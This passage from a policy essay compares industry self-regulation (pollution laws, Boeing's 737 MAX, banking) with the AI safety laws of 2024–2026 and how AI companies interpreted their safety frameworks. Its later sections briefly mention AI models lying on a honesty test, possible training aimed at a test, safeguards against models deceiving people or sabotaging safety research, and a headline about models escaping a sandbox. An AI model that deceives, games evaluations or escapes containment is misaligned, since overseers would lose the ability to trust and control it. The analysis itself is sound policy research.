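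Some of the reported improvement may also not have been real. A plant that used less than 10,000 pounds of a chemical in a year did not have to report it, so a small cut in use could remove all of its releases from the data. A later analysis suggested that this might explain up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Regulators' monitoring could raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether officials can verify the figures, according to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*. The states that passed these laws may have been those where voters and local campaigners were already pressing companies to clean up.

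Voluntary planning schemes did worse. Coglianese and Nash describe an agreement between the Environmental Protection Agency and the metal-finishing industry. About 300 firms joined and reported impressive progress since 1992, but much of it came before the scheme began in 1998. The effects of the four programmes they reviewed ranged from clearly positive to none. They concluded that requirements of this kind were worth using but too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

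### When companies keep their promises

An American company that finds, reports and corrects its own environmental violations can ask the EPA for lower penalties if it also takes steps to prevent repeat violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which commitments of this kind led to better compliance, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act.

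Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records, which regulators would most like to reform, were also less likely to follow through.

The finding about threats may still fit DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which an industry polices itself only to keep the government out. In that model, the government would do any checking the industry leaves undone, which is closer to the heavy surveillance that Short and Toffel found effective than to an explicit threat. Such a threat gives a site a reason to make a promise but no reason to keep it once officials move on. Selection may also explain part of the result, because a manager who volunteers without any threat probably cared more about compliance to begin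 with.

Nuclear power is an example of an industry body with a strong regulator behind it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams review each plant. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then inspected the plants itself, and in one case ordered the plant to shut down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But nuclear operators were few and regulation limited the competition between them, so they had less to gain from cutting corners than chemical companies did.

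### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more power over manufacturers than a trade body has over its members, because no new airliner can carry passengers without its approval. For decades it has delegated part of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers. The FAA used to choose these engineers, and they reported to it directly. Under a system it adopted in 2005, the manufacturers choose them and manage the units they work in.

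By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the agency's behalf, and a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA had begun cautiously, delegating 28 of the 87 plans for how Boeing would prove the aircraft safe. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The aircraft had new software, known as MCAS, that could push its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pitched dangerously high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, while key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request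 to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Airworthiness standards are long and detailed, so vague law was not the main problem. As with banks' risk models, the firm supplied a crucial number. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic, but the FAA approved the aircraft without knowing this.

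A House committee obtained an internal 2016 survey of Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf, in which 39 per cent of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more.

In December 2020 Congress changed direction by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and the company may not interfere with that person's work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical design features.

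An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but that employees could still face retaliation. A month earlier, the cover over an unused exit had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the four bolts that held it in place. The reform of design approval could hardly have prevented this factory error. The FAA responded by capping Boeing's production at 38 of the aircraft a month, and did not raise the limit until October 2025.

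### Five conditions

Taken together with the finance and internet cases, these studies suggest five conditions that help keep firm-written rules strict.

A minimum standard limits how lax a firm's own rules can become. Canada's banks could not use their models to escape the cap on total assets, and they came through the 2008 financial crisis well. Responsible Care set no minimum standard for emissions, and its members improved no faster than other companies. But a minimum standard helps only with what it covers, and Bear Stearns met its capital minimum until the week it collapsed.

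The regulator also needs information that does not come from the firm. Millions of customers knew how banks had sold them payment protection insurance, whereas the FAA depended on Boeing to explain how MCAS worked. Drawing on British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, Smakman and Davies (2024) argued in *New rules?* that regulators and independent bodies should develop the measures of safety, because firms that design their own tests can game them.

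To keep firm-written rules strict, supervisors must be numerous and skilled enough to question what firms tell them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at every operating power plant, while Britain's FSA had the equivalent of four and a half full-time staff supervising RBS when the bank bought ABN AMRO. Numbers are not enough, since American banks failed in 2008 with dozens of examiners on site. The duties that politicians give regulators matter too. Smakman and Davies found that a secondary duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can weaken safety work without much public benefit.

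To keep the rules they write strict, firms need to have seen the regulator use its sanctions. Nuclear operators knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut a plant down. TRUSTe, by contrast, received thousands of complaints about the websites it certified without requiring any of them to change.

Finally, someone outside the firm must control revisions to its rules. The FTC stopped Gateway Learning from applying a weaker privacy policy to data it had already collected. By contrast, Google and LinkedIn were able to drop their fact-checking commitments from the EU's disinformation code just before it gained legal force. The FAA should have controlled Boeing's change to MCAS, but much of the agency did not know about it.

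| Regime | Floor | Outside information | Enough skilled supervisors | Sanctions used | Outsider controls revisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants since 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No further meltdown |
| British payment protection insurance from 2010 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | £38.3 billion in compensation |
| FTC privacy cases | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Mixed |
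| State pollution-planning laws | No | Partly | Varied | Mainly for failing to plan | No | Early gains that faded |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | No | No | No | No | No | Members improved no faster |
| TRUSTe seals before 2014 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Certified some untrustworthy sites |
| British bank soundness, 2005–08 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Bank failures |
| SEC programme for investment banks, 2004–08 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Bear Stearns collapsed |
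| Boeing's delegated checks before 2019 | Yes | No | No | Partly | On paper | Two fatal crashes |

The two regimes with the best results both had outside information and had used sanctions, and none of the others fully met both conditions. The SEC knew that Bear Stearns held too many mortgage securities but did not act, while the FAA was willing to act but lacked information. Minimum requirements and outside control of revisions are less reliable signs of success, because some regimes that failed had them too.

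The table is suggestive at best. Its nine regimes attracted attention mostly because something went wrong, and anyone who fills it in already knows how each one turned out. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) found that systematic research comparing types of regulation is lacking and claims about their merits are too often anecdotal.

### What supervision costs

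Inspectors and independent data are expensive. Philipp Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, considers this the main lesson of the 2008 crisis. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (2026), he argues that the reforms after it worked only where governments paid for skilled supervisors, new data systems and permanent arrangements for cooperation. He thinks governments now want to regulate digital firms cheaply, and that some are relaxing rules before testing them. According to LSE, his argument draws on eighteen case studies from finance.

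The FSA's history supports Paech, since the agency rebuilt its supervision of large banks by adding staff. But his own example of a success is less convincing. He contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers with the fairly orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Officials had procedures ready for closing a failed bank, but they still had to decide over a weekend to guarantee all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The bank also had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Its supervisors had enough funding to find the problems, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time.

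Finance is also an imperfect guide to digital firms, as Paech accepts. After 2008, bank supervisors in different countries at least agreed that they wanted stability, whereas governments disagree about what they want from online platforms because privacy, free expression and innovation can conflict. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, the OECD working paper behind his argument, Paech and Cohen add that technology changes faster than finance did, that algorithms are hard to inspect, and that digital business models fall under more than one regulator.

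According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, bank supervisors can use data from past crises to estimate future losses, but regulators of newer technologies have no comparable record. The article adds that big banks must be able to survive a crisis for 30 days while governments coordinate, whereas a serious AI emergency might allow only one day.

Regulators have less leverage over digital firms, too. A bank cannot open without a licence and may need emergency loans from the central bank, so its supervisor can make demands before anything goes wrong. Most websites need no licence. Digital firms are easier to check in one respect, though. An official can open an account, buy a product or count advertisements without the company's permission, as the Commission did with Temu, whereas outsiders cannot tell whether a bank's loans are sound.

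## Who writes the detail under the new AI laws?

An official can test a public chatbot by opening an account, but not a model that its developer hasn't released or uses only internally. The AI laws of 2024 to 2026 therefore rely heavily on what developers write about themselves. The laws differ in how much of the detail developers control and in who, if anyone, can tell them it isn't good enough.

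### The European duty to reduce systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold.

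Developers of these models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The central duty, in Article 55, is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act sets no limit on how much risk may remain, so this duty is a principle. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine approaches to governing advanced AI, explains that lawmakers kept the duties broad because generative AI was so new. They left the specific measures to a code of practice.

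Thirteen independent experts drew up the EU's AI Code of Practice, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that the safety and security chapter was written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald and six vice chairs. Developers and hundreds of other participants commented on the drafts, but the experts decided the wording. By contrast, the platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code had agreed on its text themselves.

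A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to work through these steps:

1. It writes a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.
2. It identifies the risks of each model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and manipulation of people on a large scale.
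3. It tests the model and estimates how serious each risk is.
4. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk.
5. It adds safeguards until the risks are acceptable, or holds the model back.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model.

The company has most freedom at the fourth step. Signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to using them to decide whether to go ahead, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One developer might refuse to release a model that gives a novice any help in making a dangerous virus, while another might accept a model that raises the novice's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. Both could be following the code if they explained their criteria in advance.

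Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology policy, notes that a company must base its criteria on measurable capabilities and set them in advance, so that it cannot adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release. This limits companies, but only partly, because a company may still revise its framework between models as long as it tells the AI Office what it changed and why.

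The code also limits how companies may do the work. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often requires signatories to use "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The requirement therefore becomes stricter as testing methods improve, without anyone amending the code. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reads the commitment on frameworks as a duty to go beyond best practice. If that reading prevails, it will be harder for common practice to become the legal standard, the way American employers' grievance procedures did. However, the leading developers produce much of the research that defines the state of the art.

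Outside testing was one of the most disputed parts of the code. CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require it, but the code does, with two exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if the developer cannot find suitable experts. Companies argued that even with these exceptions the code went further than the Act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The developer makes the first judgement about whether either exception applies.

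### What signing the code changes

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to the *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy group.

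Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that refuses to sign the code must still prove by other means that it complies with the Act. For signatories, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, which makes its demands more predictable. Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act. The code's effect is similar to that of the industry guidance the FSA used to "confirm".

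A signatory commits to a whole chapter and cannot drop individual measures, the way Google and LinkedIn dropped their fact-checking commitments under the disinformation code. It could withdraw altogether, but would then have to justify its methods to the Commission from scratch.

For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce any of this. The duties applied from 2 August 2025 to newly released models, and the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, lists them. The AI Office can:

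- demand documents and obtain access to a model to test it;
- require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk;
- in serious cases, have a developer restrict a model or take it off the market;
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a €600 million fine. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

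The AI Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. These are what Black calls "regulatory conversations", and outsiders are no more likely to hear them. But the AI Office can check a developer's account by testing the model. The Act also created a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so it does not have to wait for the developer to report a problem.

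### The postponed duties

Another part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its requirements include risk management, good-quality data and human oversight. Lawmakers left the technical details to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose committees include many industry experts. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, and they were still not ready when the first of these requirements were about to take effect.

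In response, the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). That was six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The same law added new prohibitions and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

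The delay counts against the argument that firms and private bodies can write technical requirements faster than a legislature, because here the legislature finished first and then had to wait. Laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety still apply to these systems, but the AI Act's own requirements do not yet. Oversight has not collapsed into self-regulation, because those requirements are not yet in force for firms to interpret.

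Once the duties start, most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products will judge their own compliance before they put a system on the market. National authorities can inspect the paperwork afterwards and overrule them.

### How California gained and lost an audit duty

American states began with a much stricter proposal than Europe's. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The ban set a minimum standard, though in vague terms. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down and submit to outside audits, and a new state board would have overseen them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that rules for AI should rest on evidence about what the systems can do.

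Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, returned in 2025 with SB 53, a much narrower bill that at first did not require audits. In July an Assembly committee added an audit requirement, under which developers would have had to hire outsiders every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The requirement would have begun only in 2030, to give an AI auditing industry time to grow.

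By September the duty had gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that lawmakers had made to answer the bill's opponents:

- They removed the audits.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department now sends the legislature recommendations instead.
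- They excused false statements about risk that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework.

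The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the committee's analysis. A company that openly described weak safeguards would meet the duty to publish.

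SB 53 is therefore quite unlike a principle such as "treat customers fairly". It sets precise procedural rules but no broad duty to keep the risk low. Under such a principle, the FSA could tell a bank that following every detailed rule was not enough. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can punish a company for breaking its promises but not for promising too little. The FTC was in a similar position in its earliest privacy cases, except that SB 53 requires every large developer to make promises.

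The legislature also took the framework idea from the companies. Its findings describe published frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. Edelman's theory predicts this route from company practice to legal requirement, though in the theory judges adopt company practice gradually, without openly choosing to, and here lawmakers chose it openly. CSIS reports that modest state bills that mirror what companies already do became law, while the strictest ones failed.

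A company can also rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a framework promises 100 hours of outside testing before any release. Three days before a launch, the company cuts this to 20 hours, runs the shorter test, releases the model and publishes the change two weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the company broke the framework that was public at launch. The company could reply that it followed the framework then in force and announced the change on time. The law's text does not settle who is right.

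Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and 0.005 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If keeping a promise would delay a launch and cost a company $50 million in sales, the company would save money by breaking it, unless a court counted at least 50 violations or bad publicity made up the difference.

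The state does receive some information. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, though each company may set its own reasonable schedule. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and companies may not retaliate against them. Employees' reports may be the most valuable, because they do not depend on what managers choose to disclose.

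### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act does not require audits. The amending text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that contains no audit duty and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company only has to describe how it uses outside assessors and, when it releases a model, say how much they were involved. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) correctly reports that the final version leaves audits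 out, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists them among the law's duties and gives a starting date of July 2027.

Much of the rest copies California almost word for word, including the list of ten topics and the 30 days for publishing changes. New York left out protection for whistleblowers, but it gave the state more power in other ways:

- A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the developers will pay for it.
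- No large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years.
- Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the office has to agree to any unusual schedule for their summaries of internal risks.
- The office can write regulations "as needed" to implement the Act, and can consider requiring more reports.
- Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

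The power to write regulations matters most, because the office could add requirements without waiting for the legislature. But it probably could not use that power to set a minimum level of safety. The Act covers what developers must write, follow and disclose, and a court might reject a regulation that went beyond implementing the Act.

Illinois added the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, two years before California's abandoned audits would have begun.

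The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" each year. Its rules address some weaknesses of earlier private checks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the requirements. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

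The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Facebook did with PwC, and the text does not stop it from hiring a different one the next year. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove copies. The state receives a redacted report, and the developer can keep the redactions even if the Attorney General asks for the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since accountants may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may never have conducted a formal audit.

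A larger limit is that the auditor only has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own framework and need not assess whether that framework is strict enough. The audit could catch a firm that secretly does less than it announced, the problem in van Koten's model and at TRUSTe, but it would not catch a firm that announced very little.

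### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry sets the details by decree and guidance. It can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to stop or correct it, so companies are not the final judges of their own compliance.

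The sanctions are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and it applies to only three failures: not telling users that they are dealing with AI, not appointing a local representative, and defying an order. The ministry therefore cannot fine a company for a poor risk assessment unless the company has ignored an order to improve it. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027.

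Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote research and use. Businesses must make an effort to use AI well and are expected to cooperate with government policy. The law has no fines, but if AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case and offer guidance or advice. The government has also issued non-binding guidelines. Companies can still face penalties for what their AI does if they break copyright, privacy or criminal law.

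The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In 2023 the government published five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields, but did not put them into law. The principles have force where a regulator already has power, as with the FCA and its Consumer Duty. No regulator has general responsibility for severe risks from the most capable models. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but only with the developers' agreement. In July 2024 ministers promised to legislate for the companies that build these models, but they had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026.

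### Which laws meet the test for collapse

On paper, only Japan's law meets all three conditions for collapse: the firm alone writes the details, judges its own compliance and can loosen the terms. "Collapse" is slightly misleading here, because parliament chose a voluntary approach from the start. Developers of the most capable models are in much the same position in the United Kingdom, although it has no AI law.

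The three American laws meet two of the conditions. The developer writes the details, and it can weaken them if it publishes the change and a reason. It does not have the final say on compliance, because a court can find that it broke its own framework. But a court can enforce only what the framework contains, so control over the wording is still valuable to the developer. New York's office might reduce that control through regulations.

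The European duties for general-purpose models meet none of the conditions, because the Commission can dispute a company's view of acceptable risk, test the model itself and object to a weaker framework. South Korea's law also meets none, although the ministry has little power to punish a company that disagrees. The table covers general-purpose or frontier models, except that the rows for Japan and Britain cover AI in general.

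| Law | Sets the aim | Writes the details | Checks compliance | Punishes breaches | Revises the requirements | Conditions for collapse met on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU: reduce systemic risk | Independent experts wrote the code; developers define acceptable risk | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; Commission can test models | Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Developer revises its framework; Commission can demand more | None |
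| California SB 53 | State: publish and follow a framework | Developer | Developer; employees can report violations | Attorney General, through the courts, up to $1 million per violation | Developer, with public notice | Two |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State: publish and follow a framework | Developer; state office can add regulations | Developer; state office receives reports | Attorney General, through the courts, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developer, with public notice; state office can add regulations | Two |
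| Illinois SB 315, main duties from January 2028 | State: publish and follow a framework | Developer | Auditor whom the developer hires | Attorney General, through the courts, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developer, with public notice | Two |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | State: manage risks throughout a model's life | Ministry in outline, developer in practice | Developer reports; ministry can investigate | Ministry, up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Ministry | None |
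| Japan's 2025 AI law | State: promote AI and its proper use | Firm, with optional guidelines | Firm; government can study cases and advise | Nobody | Firm | All three |
| United Kingdom, no AI statute | Government: five non-binding principles | Existing regulators, in their own fields | Existing regulators, in their own fields | Existing regulators, under existing law | Existing regulators | None where a regulator has power; elsewhere there is no law to collapse |

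## How have the AI laws fared in practice?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Both laws rely on the companies' own frontier AI frameworks, so what the laws could achieve in their first year depended on how much the companies promised in them.

### What the frameworks promised

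At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies told governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and twelve did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The criteria cover four areas, which count equally towards the overall score. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more checked that the companies were scored consistently. The table shows two of the four areas.

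| Company | Overall | Analysing risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
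| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best provision from any company on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The last row gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the strongest wording any competitor had used on each point. Its score is three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not promising what a rival already promises. Even the imaginary company scores only 39 per cent on risk analysis, probably because the methods are still immature.

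Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. The EU's code gives companies the most freedom on this point, and an auditor hired under Illinois's law would have little to check companies against. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors', so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking a promise.

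These scores are based on what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score worse than a careless one with a long document. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and published test results, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers scored versions of the frameworks that predate SB 53, so the figures are a baseline for judging the laws' effects.

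### How companies interpreted their own commitments

Much of the evidence on whether companies kept these promises comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants stronger laws. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's main cases.

xAI had made an unusually precise promise. Under its framework of August 2025, it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that loss of control may be a greater danger with models that carry out tasks on their own. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the state could not have acted on it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. That could reflect real improvement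 or training aimed at the test, and the score alone cannot show which.

Anyone could see the mismatch because xAI had published a number. But according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained other numerical capability limits that the final version left out, and Grok 4 already exceeded the draft's limits on hacking.

Google's case depended on whether an updated product counted as new. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises fresh evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests and found Deep Think safe. A week afterwards Google released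 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but rests on the scores and the timing.

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released that same month, came closest to a legal test of SB 53. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The framework requires safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken the law.

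OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though it admitted having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for independent work.

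OpenAI may have been sincere, but it wrote the requirement, settled its meaning around the time a model triggered it, and then judged an ability it could not reliably measure. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not tell them to read ambiguous frameworks that way. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the law and could not comment on investigations.

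### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic, which had the highest score, endorsed SB 53. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, it published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive and graded that one instead.

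If a law punishes companies for breaking their promises, they have a reason to make fewer promises, as the FTC found with privacy policies. A voluntary safety policy still has some legal weight, because a company that misdescribes its safety practices can face a deception claim under general consumer law.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the voluntary policy and dropped its central commitment, which was to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, argued that the commitment had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements because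 of that pressure.

The evidence from banking supports Karnofsky's worry. A company that must stop work if its own tests find a dangerous ability faces much the same temptation as the German banks whose risk estimates set their capital. But that temptation is an equally good reason to have someone else run the tests, and Anthropic instead removed the requirement to stop.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that competitors OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, which they could do without anyone's permission.

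According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball defends SB 53's approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. These cases don't refute Ball, since officials might have chosen worse standards, but they show that companies used the flexibility for more than keeping up with the technology. Kaplan, for example, gave competition as the reason for the change.

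### The Hugging Face break-in

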